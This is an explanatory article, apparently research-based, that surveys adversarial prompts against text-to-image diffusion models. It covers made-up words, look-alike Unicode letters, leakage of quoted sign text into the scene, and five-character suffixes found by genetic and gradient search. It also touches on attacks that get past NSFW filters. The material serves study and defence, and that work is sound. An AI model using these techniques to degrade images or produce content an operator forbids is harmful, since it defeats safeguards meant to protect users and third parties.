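# Adversarial prompts against text-to-image diffusion models: distorted objects, lost fidelity and unsafe images

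## How a prompt steers a diffusion model and what an attack tries to change

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that draws a picture from a written description, the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using the prompt to guide each one. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen are examples. An adversarial prompt is one that someone has changed or written so that the picture departs from what the model's user or operator intends. A change as small as a typing error or a few random characters at the end of a sentence can remove an object from the picture or turn it into something else. Other adversarial prompts lead a model to produce sexual or violent images that its operator forbids.

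*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the weaknesses behind these attacks into two kinds. A model lacks robustness when ordinary changes in a prompt's wording make its images stop matching the prompt's meaning. It lacks safety when people can use it to make malicious images. Most of the attacks and defences in the survey use Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public.

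In all this work, the attacker leaves the model unchanged. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) also surveys two threats distinct from adversarial prompts. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training so that a hidden trigger later produces a chosen output. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training data.

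### One prompt, step by step

*Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers*, a tutorial from Hugging Face, the company that maintains the Diffusers software library, shows how Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates an image from the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse". The prompt is not adversarial, so the example is useful for seeing where an attack could interfere with the normal process.

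A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word usually has its own token, while a nonsense string breaks into several fragments. The tokenizer then pads or truncates the list to a fixed length. A network called the text encoder turns each token into an embedding, a vector that a model uses to represent text or an image. These embeddings steer image generation. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022) gives the size of the encoder's output as 77 positions with 768 numbers each. The astronaut sentence has eight words, so most of those positions hold padding.

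The encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion is the text half of CLIP, a model trained to place matching texts and images close together. According to *oboro* (2025), a paper on training an image generator with limited data, CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. The developers of Stable Diffusion did not train this encoder any further. If CLIP maps two prompts to the same embeddings, the image-making part of the model therefore receives the same input for both and cannot be trained to tell them apart.

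A picture begins as a block of 4 × 64 × 64 random numbers, determined by a seed. This block, called the latent, is a compressed stand-in for an image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour channels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this compression because training diffusion models on full pixels was slow and expensive. The same prompt, seed and settings always give the same picture, but changing the seed gives a different one.

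A second network, the denoiser, does the drawing. During training it receives latents of real images, $z_0$, with a known amount of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ mixed in:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the time step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, until only noise is left. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ has to guess the noise from the noisy latent, the time step and the embeddings $c$ of the caption, and training minimises the squared error of the guess:

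$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2$$

The caption helps the denoiser estimate the noise, because a word such as "horse" narrows down what the noisy image could show. At generation time, the denoiser starts from a latent of pure noise instead of a real image with noise added. It estimates the noise, a rule called the scheduler subtracts part of that estimate, and the process repeats.

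The words enter the denoiser through cross-attention. In Stable Diffusion the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then expands it again, and it has cross-attention layers at several resolutions. Rombach and colleagues define each such layer as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the positions of the half-finished image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the token embeddings, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. For each image position, the softmax yields one weight per token, and the layer uses these weights to average the tokens' values. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a review of image generators, describes the result as a soft alignment between parts of the prompt and regions of the picture. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*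 (2022) plots this alignment for Google's Imagen, with one map for the word "bear" and another for "bird" at successive steps in generating the same picture.

Two properties of this layer matter for attacks. First, the weights at each image position add up to one, so a token added to the prompt can only gain weight by taking it from other tokens, including "horse". Second, the text affects the image only through the embeddings, so an edit that leaves them unchanged cannot change the image, though it may still change how a filter classifies the text.

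The tutorial runs 25 denoising steps. More steps generally give a better picture. The 2022 Hugging Face post shows an image made with only 15 steps, which has the same composition but faults in the astronaut's suit and the horse's shape. After the last step, a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass, without using the prompt.

### Guidance

Left to itself, a denoiser of this kind follows the prompt rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the remedy that Stable Diffusion uses. *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen among the other models that adopted it. At every step the denoiser makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines them:

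$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\bigr)$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)$ is the noise estimate for a plausible picture of anything at all. The difference in brackets is what the prompt contributes. The guidance scale $s$ sets how far to go in that direction. With $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, with $s=1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary estimate for the prompt, and above 1 the sampler overshoots, moving away from the unprompted picture. Hugging Face's default for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as $(1+w)$ times the estimate with the prompt minus $w$ times the estimate without it. Their $w$ equals $s-1$, so a scale of 7.5 is a $w$ of 6.5.)

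One network can supply both estimates because its trainers sometimes withhold the caption. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* model card, they did so 10 per cent of the time for the later checkpoints of version 1. Strong guidance reduces the variety of the images. Ho and Salimans found the same trade-off between the quality of single samples and the diversity of the whole set that earlier methods had shown.

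Guidance also magnifies the effect of tampering. If an attacker replaces the embeddings $c$ with $c'$ and everything else stays fixed, the empty-prompt terms cancel and the guided estimate changes by $s\,(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t))$. At the default setting, this is 7.5 times the change in the denoiser's raw output. The formula is exact for one step only. Over 25 steps the two latents diverge, and the formula does not show whether the later differences will accumulate or cancel. Because the change depends on $s$, attacks tested at different guidance scales are hard to compare.

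### What newer models change

The parts of this pipeline have kept their roles, but their contents have changed considerably, starting with the text encoder. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second encoder and used a U-Net three times as large. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 pair CLIP with T5, a language model that handles syntax and spelling better. The *Qwen-Image* line replaces the pair with one model trained on both language and images. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) justifies this partly because such a model has already aligned words with pictures, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) keeps the design with a newer encoder, again frozen. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses an encoder from the same family and lists long prompts, counting and spatial relations among its reasons.

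The denoiser has changed too. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) replaced the U-Net with a transformer in which text tokens and image patches have separate weights but share one attention operation. Information therefore flows in both directions between text and image. Each layer revises the representation of "horse" based on the emerging image, whereas the text embeddings in the older design stay fixed as the image changes.

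Esser and colleagues also use a simpler path between noise and image, called rectified flow. Noisy training examples lie on a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean latent and $\epsilon$ is the noise. The network learns the velocity along this line, $\epsilon - x_0$, whereas the older denoiser learned the noise. To generate an image, a sampler follows the predicted velocity from pure noise back to a clean latent. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the same process for the Qwen-Image models, which also use a decoder to turn the final latent into pixels.

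Current models still depend on embeddings, but older experiments are a less reliable guide to how they behave. An attack tuned to CLIP does not directly target a model that encodes its prompts with Qwen3-VL. Until someone tests the attack on such a model, its success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is only weak evidence that it would work there.

### The attack as an optimisation

Because the seed is random, a prompt does not determine one picture. It determines a distribution of pictures. Let $x$ be the clean prompt, meaning the prompt as the user meant it, before any change, and let $x'$ be a changed version. In its general form an attack then solves

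$$\max_{x'}\; D\bigl(p(y \mid x'),\, p(y \mid x)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) \le \delta$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of images $y$ for a prompt, $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, $d$ measures how much the text has changed, and $\delta$ is the budget for that change. The budget might be two edited characters, or one added word.

Nobody can compute $D$ exactly, so each study puts something measurable in its place. Zhang and colleagues describe three substitutes. The cheapest compares the embeddings of the two prompts and never draws a picture. Another runs the image through a classifier and pushes its label away from the original one. The last draws $N$ pictures for each prompt and estimates the gap between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its squared form is

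$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j) + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y'_i, y'_j) - \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y'_j)$$

Here $k$ measures the similarity of two images, $y_i$ are images from the clean prompt, and $y'_j$ are images from the changed prompt. The value is large when images resemble others from their own prompt more than those from the other prompt. With few samples, it is above zero even for two batches from the same prompt, because the first two sums also compare each image with itself. A careful study therefore needs a baseline that compares two batches from the clean prompt. A single before-and-after pair with different seeds is very weak evidence that the changed prompt had an effect.

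An attack's edit budget, which limits how much it can change the prompt, needs as much scrutiny as its objective. A different image counts as a failure only if a human reader would still take the changed prompt to mean what the clean one meant, and a limit on edited characters cannot guarantee that. For example, changing one letter turns "an astronaut riding a horse" into "an astronaut riding a house". The two prompts produce very different images, but the model has followed the text in both cases.

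Attacks of this kind are untargeted because any departure from the clean images counts as success. A targeted attack aims at a particular output. Zhang and colleagues use "targeted" only for attacks that get past safeguards to produce malicious content, but the term applies equally well to attacks that make the model draw a chosen harmless object in place of the one in the prompt. In a targeted attack, the objective changes sign, and the attacker minimises the distance to the desired images.

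How an attacker searches for $x'$ depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients and can calculate which change to the embeddings would change the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only try prompts and look at the results, as a customer of a paid service would. Attacks on the text encoder alone fall between the two, because they need gradients from CLIP, which anyone can download, but nothing from the denoiser. Zhang and colleagues count them as white-box.

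The same survey sorts the changes by size. A character-level change alters, adds or removes characters within a word, as in "astronuat". A word-level change replaces, inserts or deletes whole words, and the survey counts a five-character nonsense string at the end of the prompt as an inserted word. A sentence-level change rewrites the prompt. Larger changes give the attacker more options but make it harder to claim that the prompt kept its meaning.

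### Four aims

Different attacks try to spoil different properties of the image. The examples in the table are illustrative, and the first three start from the astronaut prompt.

| Aim | Example of the harm | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | Astronaut and horse are both present, but the picture is blurred and the textures are smeared | FID against a reference set; human ratings |
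| Object distortion | The horse is missing, has too many legs, has fused with the rider or has become another animal | Label from an image classifier or object detector; human inspection |
| Loss of fidelity | A sharp picture of an astronaut standing next to a horse | CLIP score against the clean prompt; test sets for attributes and relations |
| NSFW content | A service that forbids sexual images delivers one | Attack success rate, with a classifier or human raters as judge |

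The rows overlap because fidelity is how well the image matches the whole prompt, including its objects, attributes and relations. A missing horse, for example, is both a distorted object and a loss of fidelity. Image quality does not depend on the prompt, so a flawless photograph of an empty beach has high quality but no fidelity if the prompt asked for something else.

In the first three rows, the user is harmed, having asked for an astronaut on a horse and received something worse. The operator wanted to deliver the right picture too, and gains nothing from the error. There may be no adversary. Researchers take that role to find the worst case, but in daily use the damage can come from a typo or a prompt copied from somewhere else.

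Attacks that produce NSFW content ("not safe for work": sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing images that a service forbids) harm different people than the other attacks do. The person who types the prompt is often the attacker and gets the picture they wanted. The operator's rule has failed, and the harm can fall on people who never used the system, such as someone whose likeness appears in a fake sexual image. The clean prompt in this case is the open request that the service would have refused. A close match between the picture and what the attacker wanted is what the safeguards exist to prevent, whereas in the other three rows a close match to the request would be a good result. An unsafe picture harms both the user and the operator only when the prompt was innocent.

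### Where the safeguards sit

Operators can intervene at three points in the pipeline. A prompt filter checks the text before it reaches the text encoder and rejects or rewrites prompts it classifies as unsafe. In concept removal, developers change the generator's weights so that it no longer draws a given subject, whatever the prompt. An image checker examines the picture after the decoder produces it. Stable Diffusion shipped with an image checker, and Hugging Face's 2022 post says that a black image may mean the checker has detected NSFW content. The post also advises users who think the checker is wrong to adjust the prompt or the seed, so false alarms were a known problem from the start.

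The prompt filter has to predict the picture from words alone, and it can misclassify prompts unlike those in its training data (out-of-distribution prompts). The image checker examines the picture itself, but only after the generator has finished it. Both filters are separate from the generator, which suits a hosted service better than a model that people download and run themselves. Concept removal changes the model's weights, so downloaded copies include it, but it can damage harmless subjects that the network represents similarly to the forbidden one.

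### The basic measures

The CLIP score is the similarity of an image and a text as measured by CLIP, normally the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. An attack on fidelity should be scored against the clean prompt, since a high score against the changed prompt would only show that the model had followed the change. Scores vary within a narrow range. In one set of experiments by Esser and colleagues, ten variants of a model trained on the same images scored between 0.200 and 0.234, so a drop of 0.02 is large. Some papers multiply the score by a constant such as 100, which makes numbers from different studies look further apart than they are. When CLIP's text encoder also steers the generator, the score may be subject to the same weakness that the attack exploits.

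FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far a set of images lies from a reference set, and lower is closer. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector of features. One then fits a bell-shaped distribution to each set, with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, and computes

$$\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

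FID describes a set of images rather than a single one, and it needs many images to be stable. Its formula does not include the prompt. The value also depends on the feature network. Esser and colleagues used CLIP features instead of the usual ones, so their values can't be compared directly with standard FID values. FID and CLIP score can disagree, so an attack paper that reports only one of them covers only one kind of damage. Among the same ten variants, the one with the highest CLIP score, 0.234, had the worst FID, 147.69.

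Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success, and these definitions vary. One study of unsafe images may count every prompt that passes the filter, while another counts only those that also produce a picture a classifier flags. The rate also depends on how many tries each prompt gets. If each picture from a certain prompt had a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, a study that counted single pictures would report 30 per cent. A study that allowed four seeds per prompt and counted a success if any picture was unsafe would report 76 per cent.

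## Observations of single prompts: made-up words, look-alike letters and rendered text

Research on these attacks began in 2022, when people noticed odd prompts. Someone typed a meaningless string, got images of birds several times in a row, and published the string. One reproducible case proves that an effect exists, but it does not show how common the effect is unless the finder also reports the strings that did not work. It also rarely establishes the cause, because several explanations usually fit the same few images.

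### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, had only black-box access to OpenAI's model. DALL-E 2 was bad at spelling, and prompts that called for written words usually produced pictures containing gibberish. They entered "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and used the gibberish from the resulting picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Repeating the farmers prompt yielded a longer string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced insects. When they joined the bird and insect strings with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating insects. They concluded that the model seemed to have its own vocabulary.

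Their paper is fairly open about how unreliable these results were. The insect string gave insects in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. The bird string was more consistent, but when the prompt also specified a style it sometimes gave flying insects. Much of the gibberish gave random pictures when they fed it back to the model, and finding a string that worked took a lot of experimentation. *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary*, a news summary of the paper, notes that the number of attempts behind the bird result is unspecified. That number matters a great deal because, if one nonsense string in fifty gave consistent pictures by luck, someone who tried two hundred would expect to find four.

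The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* raises two more doubts. Few people had access to DALL-E 2 at the time, so outsiders mostly saw images that someone had selected. The model also produces an image for every prompt, even one it cannot interpret, which left Daras and Dimakis plenty of room in explaining the results. When one "subtitle" from the farmers' supposed conversation about vegetables produced birds, their paper suggested that the birds were interfering with the vegetables.

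The evidence that certain nonsense strings have a stable link to a subject is stronger than the evidence that the gibberish in a picture translates what the prompt asked for. Bach (2022), in a Twitter thread, accepted the first claim but called the second spurious, because the model assembles letters from fragments and cannot spell consistently, so the strings in the pictures differ every time. The published cases support him. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a string that produces birds in several settings, while the translation claim rests on a few loosely matched examples.

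Daras and Dimakis conjectured that the bird string produces images of birds because CLIP's text encoder gives it an embedding close to that of "bird". They did not measure how close the two embeddings are.

### Why made-up words work

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, looked for the cause in CLIP's tokenizer. It uses byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from single characters by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text. "Apoploe" is not a word, so the tokenizer splits it, probably into "apo", "plo" and "e". Millière points out that "apo" and "plo" also begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families (swifts and weavers). If CLIP learned from captions that paired those names with photographs of birds, the pieces alone may move an embedding towards birds, especially when nothing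 else in the prompt pulls it elsewhere.

If this explanation is right, anyone who knows the pieces should be able to build such a word on purpose. Millière built one from pieces of the words for "birds" in four languages.

| Piece of "uccoisegeljaros" | Source word | Language |
|---|---|---|
| ucc | uccelli | Italian |
| oise | oiseaux | French |
| gel | Vögel | German |
| jaros | pájaros | Spanish |

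Millière made up a word by combining parts of words for "bird" from several languages, and DALL-E 2 drew birds. The same method produced butterflies, rabbits, lizards and aeroplanes, for which he showed unselected sample pictures. It also works within one language, as with "happeerful", from "happy" and "cheerful", though a human reader can guess the meaning of that word. This is better evidence than the original discovery because Millière chose what each word should mean before generating the pictures. However, there are only a few pictures per word and no count of the words that failed.

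He thought the term "hidden vocabulary" might be misleading for several reasons. Many of the strings from DALL-E 2's pictures have no consistent link to any subject. Those that do, such as the bird string, may work less reliably than an ordinary English word. And if the link runs through fragments of Latin names, the strings are partial matches to words that people wrote in captions, not new words invented by the model.

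Shared word pieces can't fully explain the effect, though. Millière also cut the source words arbitrarily, ignoring the tokenizer's boundaries, and the resulting words ("voiscellpajaraux", "oisvogajaro") produced images of birds just as well. Other invented words contain no meaningful piece of any real word and work by general resemblance. "Woldenbüchel" produced views of a German or Austrian village, and "vacyloraxin" looks like a medicine's name. The Conversation adds that removing single characters from the gibberish spoils the images in very specific ways, and that the invented words do not reliably combine as words of a language would.

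The results also vary by model. Millière repeated some prompts on DALL-E mini, a smaller system that has a different tokenizer and is not a diffusion model. "Farpapmaripterling", built from four words for "butterfly", gave butterflies on DALL-E 2 and mushrooms on DALL-E mini, while "maripofarterling" gave butterflies on both. "Voiscellpajaraux" gave houses on DALL-E mini. Millière suggests that this might count as a success of the other kind, since the word looks French and so do the buildings. That may be right, but an explanation that fits both birds and houses is little help in predicting what the next invented word will produce, and he grants that such predictions are difficult at present.

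### Letters that only look Latin

Unlike a made-up word, a look-alike letter is hard to spot, so it meets the strictest version of the edit budget, which requires the changed prompt to look the same as the clean one. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate entries for the Latin A (U+0041), the Greek capital alpha (U+0391) and the Cyrillic A (U+0410). These letters look practically identical on screen, but they are different inputs to a tokenizer.

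Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, replaced letters in short prompts for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 with homoglyphs, or look-alike characters. With a Greek alpha as the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine", DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. Replacing the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic look-alike changed the women's faces, clothing and jewellery to match the culture associated with the character. The edited words were articles and prepositions, which don't describe anything to draw.

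Unlike the earlier reports, this one includes counts. For Stable Diffusion, the team wrote ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about other topics such as food, clothing and religion. They generated 100 pictures for each prompt with and without one foreign character, using the same seeds. Here they inserted the character between two words instead of replacing a letter, to keep every word's spelling intact. A second model, BLIP-2, then answered a question about each picture, for instance whether the people had an African appearance. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers without and with the character.

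| Origin of the character | People | Buildings | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.8 → 9.8 | 6.9 → 54.5 | 8.9 → 43.3 |
| Cyrillic | 0.5 → 1.3 | 0 → 10.5 | 1.9 → 8.9 |
| Arabic | 4.7 → 45.4 | 0 → 39.1 | 15.8 → 60.0 |
| Korean | 0.8 → 67.7 | 0 → 3.4 | 21.8 → 55.7 |
| African | 12.3 → 99.1 | 0.9 → 34.8 | 19.7 → 64.1 |

The 99.1 per cent figure reflects what BLIP-2 classes as African, and BLIP-2 has stereotypes of its own. Comparing the results with pictures from Latin-only prompts removes some of this bias, and the shifts are too large to be noise. A second measure, the CLIP similarity between each picture and a prompt that named the culture, gave the same pattern. It used a different CLIP model from the one inside the generator.

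The evidence for DALL-E 2 is anecdotal because its interface did not allow fixed seeds and returned four images per prompt, and the measurements varied widely. For the letter ọ, which is used in both Vietnamese and an alphabet for several African languages, DALL-E 2 drew Vietnamese features, while Stable Diffusion drew African ones.

Struppek and colleagues investigated the cause further than the studies of made-up words did. They took the difference between the embeddings of a foreign character and a Latin one and added it to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures shifted towards the foreign character's culture although the prompt contained no foreign character. Because the intervention was on the encoder's output, it locates the association there. In the preprint of the same paper, Struppek and colleagues (2022) also found that CLIP places the characters of all five scripts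 they tested closer to words for the matching culture than to words such as "Western", with effect sizes from 1.07 to 1.86 standard deviations. A version of CLIP trained on a hundred languages showed no significant association, which suggests that the bias comes from training mostly on English, where a Greek letter is rare and tends to appear near Greek subjects. However, the size of an association in the encoder is a poor guide to its effect on the pictures, since Cyrillic had the largest effect size of the five scripts but changed the images least.

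The remedy they tested retrains the encoder to treat the look-alikes as Latin letters. It starts with two copies of the encoder, a frozen one $E$ and a trainable one $E'$, and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{z\in B} S\bigl(E(z),E'(z)\bigr)\;-\;\sum_{h\in H}\frac{1}{|B_h|}\sum_{z\in B_h} S\bigl(E(z),E'(z\oplus h)\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is cosine similarity, $B$ and $B_h$ are batches of English prompts, $H$ is the set of look-alikes to neutralise, and $z\oplus h$ is the prompt $z$ with one Latin letter replaced by the look-alike $h$. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts close to their original values, so the image generator needs no retraining. The second moves the embedding of each altered prompt towards that of its clean version. After 500 steps, training had removed nearly all of the cultural shift caused by the five characters, and FID rose slightly, from 17.05 to 17.22.

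The fix works only for the characters on its list. Blocking every non-Latin character would cover more, but it would stop people from writing names and concepts that have no Latin spelling. The effect may not always need fixing, either. These models lean towards Western imagery by default, and Struppek and colleagues note that users could type a letter from their own script to move away from it. The experiments also used only short prompts. In longer ones the effect can become unnoticeable, and an explicit detail such as a hair colour can override it.

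### Words meant only for the sign

Image generators can now render readable text, which has created a new way for words in a prompt to alter the picture unintentionally. A user who wants a sign in a scene puts its wording in quotation marks within the scene description. The wording should affect only the sign, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, found that it often affects the rest of the picture as well. When one prompt asked for a bus station with a large sign that says "A brown leather suitcase by the door", a suitcase appeared outside the sign. This loss of fidelity occurs even though nobody has tampered with the prompt.

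The tests covered four open models and two commercial ones, using 60 harmless targets. Half the targets were local, such as a dog or a red jacket, and half concerned the whole picture, such as fog or a watercolour style. Each target appeared only in the quoted wording, in three phrasings. Each phrasing was used in two scenes, one where the target was plausible and one where it was less plausible, which gave six requests per target and 360 pictures per model. Software then located the lettering in each picture and blurred or covered it so that the judge, a vision-language model, could not read the target there. The judge answered two questions about whether the target was visible elsewhere in the picture, and an average score above 0.5 counted as leakage.

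| Model | Share of requested words legible | Mean leakage score | Targets that leaked at least once in six requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-2-dev | 0.556 | 0.644 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.573 | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.737 | 0.379 | 78.3% |
| LongCat | 0.740 | 0.382 | 71.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.921 | 0.727 | 98.3% |
| Nano-Banana-2 | 0.943 | 0.669 | 98.3% |

The last column averages 88.9 per cent across the six models, but the repeated tries inflate it. If each request independently leaked 30 per cent of the time, the figure would already be 88 per cent. The mean score is a better guide to a typical request in the test, but it does not transfer to everyday use, because the quoted wordings were descriptions of scenes or outright instructions such as "create a dog", while the text on most real signs is more like "Exit".

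There is good evidence that the effect exists. Pictures made from the same scene with other wording on the sign never scored above 0.5, so the scene descriptions alone did not produce the targets. Two of the paper's authors also rated all 1,440 pictures from the open models by hand. They agreed with 97 per cent of the leaks the automatic judge reported, but it missed about 18 per cent of the leaks they saw, so the automatic figures are more likely too low than too high.

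Better spelling evidently does not prevent leaks, since the commercial models wrote the word correctly in 92 per cent of their strong leaks. In the open models, some leaks may occur because the model fails to write the word and draws the thing instead. The key word was missing from the lettering in 34 per cent of their strong leaks and misspelled in 43 per cent.

Li and colleagues attribute the leakage to the shared encoding of the prompt. The text encoder processes the scene and the sign together, and in a diffusion transformer every text token can influence every patch of the image, so nothing confines the quoted words to the sign. In FLUX-2-dev, they found that the match between the quoted wording and the rest of the picture peaked around denoising step 20, while the lettering kept improving until about step 30. The scene therefore takes on the meaning of the words before the letters are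 finished. Attention maps also support this explanation. When a dog leaked into the scene, attention for the quoted tokens extended to the patches where the dog appeared. This is only a correlation, however, and the maps could look the same if the dog had come first.

Their mitigation tests more directly whether early use of the words' meaning causes the leakage. For the first 20 steps, it masks the parts of the embedding that carry most of the quoted text's meaning, then restores them so that the model can finish the letters. On 120 prompts designed to provoke leakage, the share that leaked fell from 97.5 to 65.0 per cent, with the lettering about as legible as before. Early use of the words' meaning is therefore at least part of the cause in this model, though most of the prompts still leaked. The method also made text less legible on ordinary requests. On a benchmark where pictures contain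 several pieces of text, the share of legible words dropped from 0.937 to 0.867. The method needs access to the model's internals, and they tried it only on FLUX-2-dev.

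## Experiments on the text encoder alone

Struppek and colleagues shifted pictures towards another culture by changing only the output of the text encoder. If small prompt edits cause harm by changing that output, an attacker can search for harmful edits using the encoder alone, without the slow step of generating images. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu tested this idea in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (2023). They call their attack query-free because the search never runs the image generator. An earlier attack that they cite needed 10,000 queries to the generator for each adversarial prompt.

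### Five characters at the end of a prompt

The attacker adds one word of five characters to the clean prompt $x$, which gives the changed prompt $x'$. With $\tau$ for CLIP's text encoder, the attack solves

$$\min_{x'}\; \cos\bigl(\tau(x), \tau(x')\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls whichever way they diverge, so the attack is untargeted.

CLIP's design helps explain why nonsense at the end of a prompt can affect the image. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that each token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix therefore leaves the vectors for "black" and "bicycle" unchanged. But the vectors after the suffix, including those for padding, contain information from the whole prompt, and the generator also uses them.

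Those later positions carry much of the meaning. *Padding Tone* (2025) compared ordinary pictures with pictures made from the vector of the end-of-text marker alone. The average CLIP score fell only from 0.33 to 0.31 for Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 for SDXL. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) replaced either the word vectors or the end marker's vector with zeros or random noise. The pictures matched the prompt better when the end marker's vector was kept than when the word vectors were.

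A keyboard has about 95 printable characters, so there are nearly eight billion possible five-character strings. Zhuang and colleagues compared three ways to search them:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) treats the suffix as a choice among candidate tokens and uses CLIP's gradients to improve that choice, here over 100 steps.
- The greedy search picks the five characters that lower the similarity most. It can miss characters that only work in combination.
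- The genetic search keeps a population of 20 candidate suffixes, scores each one with the formula, and produces new candidates by mutation for 50 generations. That is about 1,000 runs of the text encoder per prompt and none of the denoiser.

The team attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose text encoder comes from the public CLIP model ViT-L/14. They used ChatGPT to write 20 prompts describing simple scenes and generated 10 pictures for each. As a control, they added five random characters to the prompts. The table gives the mean CLIP scores. The first row compares each picture with the clean prompt. The second row is for the object-erasing attack described below, and compares each picture with the phrase "This is a photo of" followed by the object.

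| Attack | No change | Random | Greedy | PGD | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.277 | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.226 | 0.203 |
| Erasing an object | 0.229 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

Random characters, used as a control, lowered the untargeted score by 0.006, while the genetic search lowered it by 0.074. The damage therefore comes from the choice of characters, not from gibberish as such. Even with only twenty prompts, this gap is too large to be chance. The genetic search scores have a standard deviation of 0.042, which gives a standard error of about 0.01 even if only the prompts count as independent.

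The size of the effect on other prompts is much less certain. Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CAHS-Attack*, reran the genetic version as a baseline for their own method. On 1,000 prompts of the form "A photo of [class]", it lowered the score from 0.279 to 0.257. On longer, more detailed prompts, the score stayed at 0.318. A rerun by the developers of a rival method may understate the effect, but five characters would plausibly do less to a long description, which contains more information for the encoder to use.

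### The WALL-E check

One successful suffix suggested a simpler explanation. Zhuang and colleagues' search added a string starting with "E$9" to "A black bicycle against a brick wall", and the resulting images showed robots. CLIP may have interpreted "wall" and "E" together as WALL-E, the robot in the animated film. If so, the encoder would have correctly recognized the robot's name, and the search would not have revealed a flaw in the encoder.

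To check, they generated 10 images for each of several prompt variants, using the same seeds. The clean prompt scored 0.293. Adding a plain "E" gave 0.297, adding "WALLE" gave 0.291, and changing "wall" to "wall-E" gave 0.285. The original suffix gave 0.217. The "wall-E" variant produced a robot only rarely.

The film title alone therefore can't account for the effect. It could still contribute, since "E" might act together with the symbols that follow. Two more prompts would have tested this, one with the symbols but no "E" and one with the full suffix after a noun other than "wall". The check also covers only one of the 20 prompts, so other suffixes may have worked through associations that nobody noticed.

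### Erasing one object

An untargeted attack may change anything in the picture. To remove one object and keep the rest, Zhuang and colleagues first worked out which dimensions of the embedding respond to that object. They asked ChatGPT for $n$ simple sentences that all end with the object, such as "A bird flew high in the sky and a young man". Deleting the ending gives a second version of each sentence. If $s_i$ is the sentence with the object and $s_i'$ the one without it, the difference vector is

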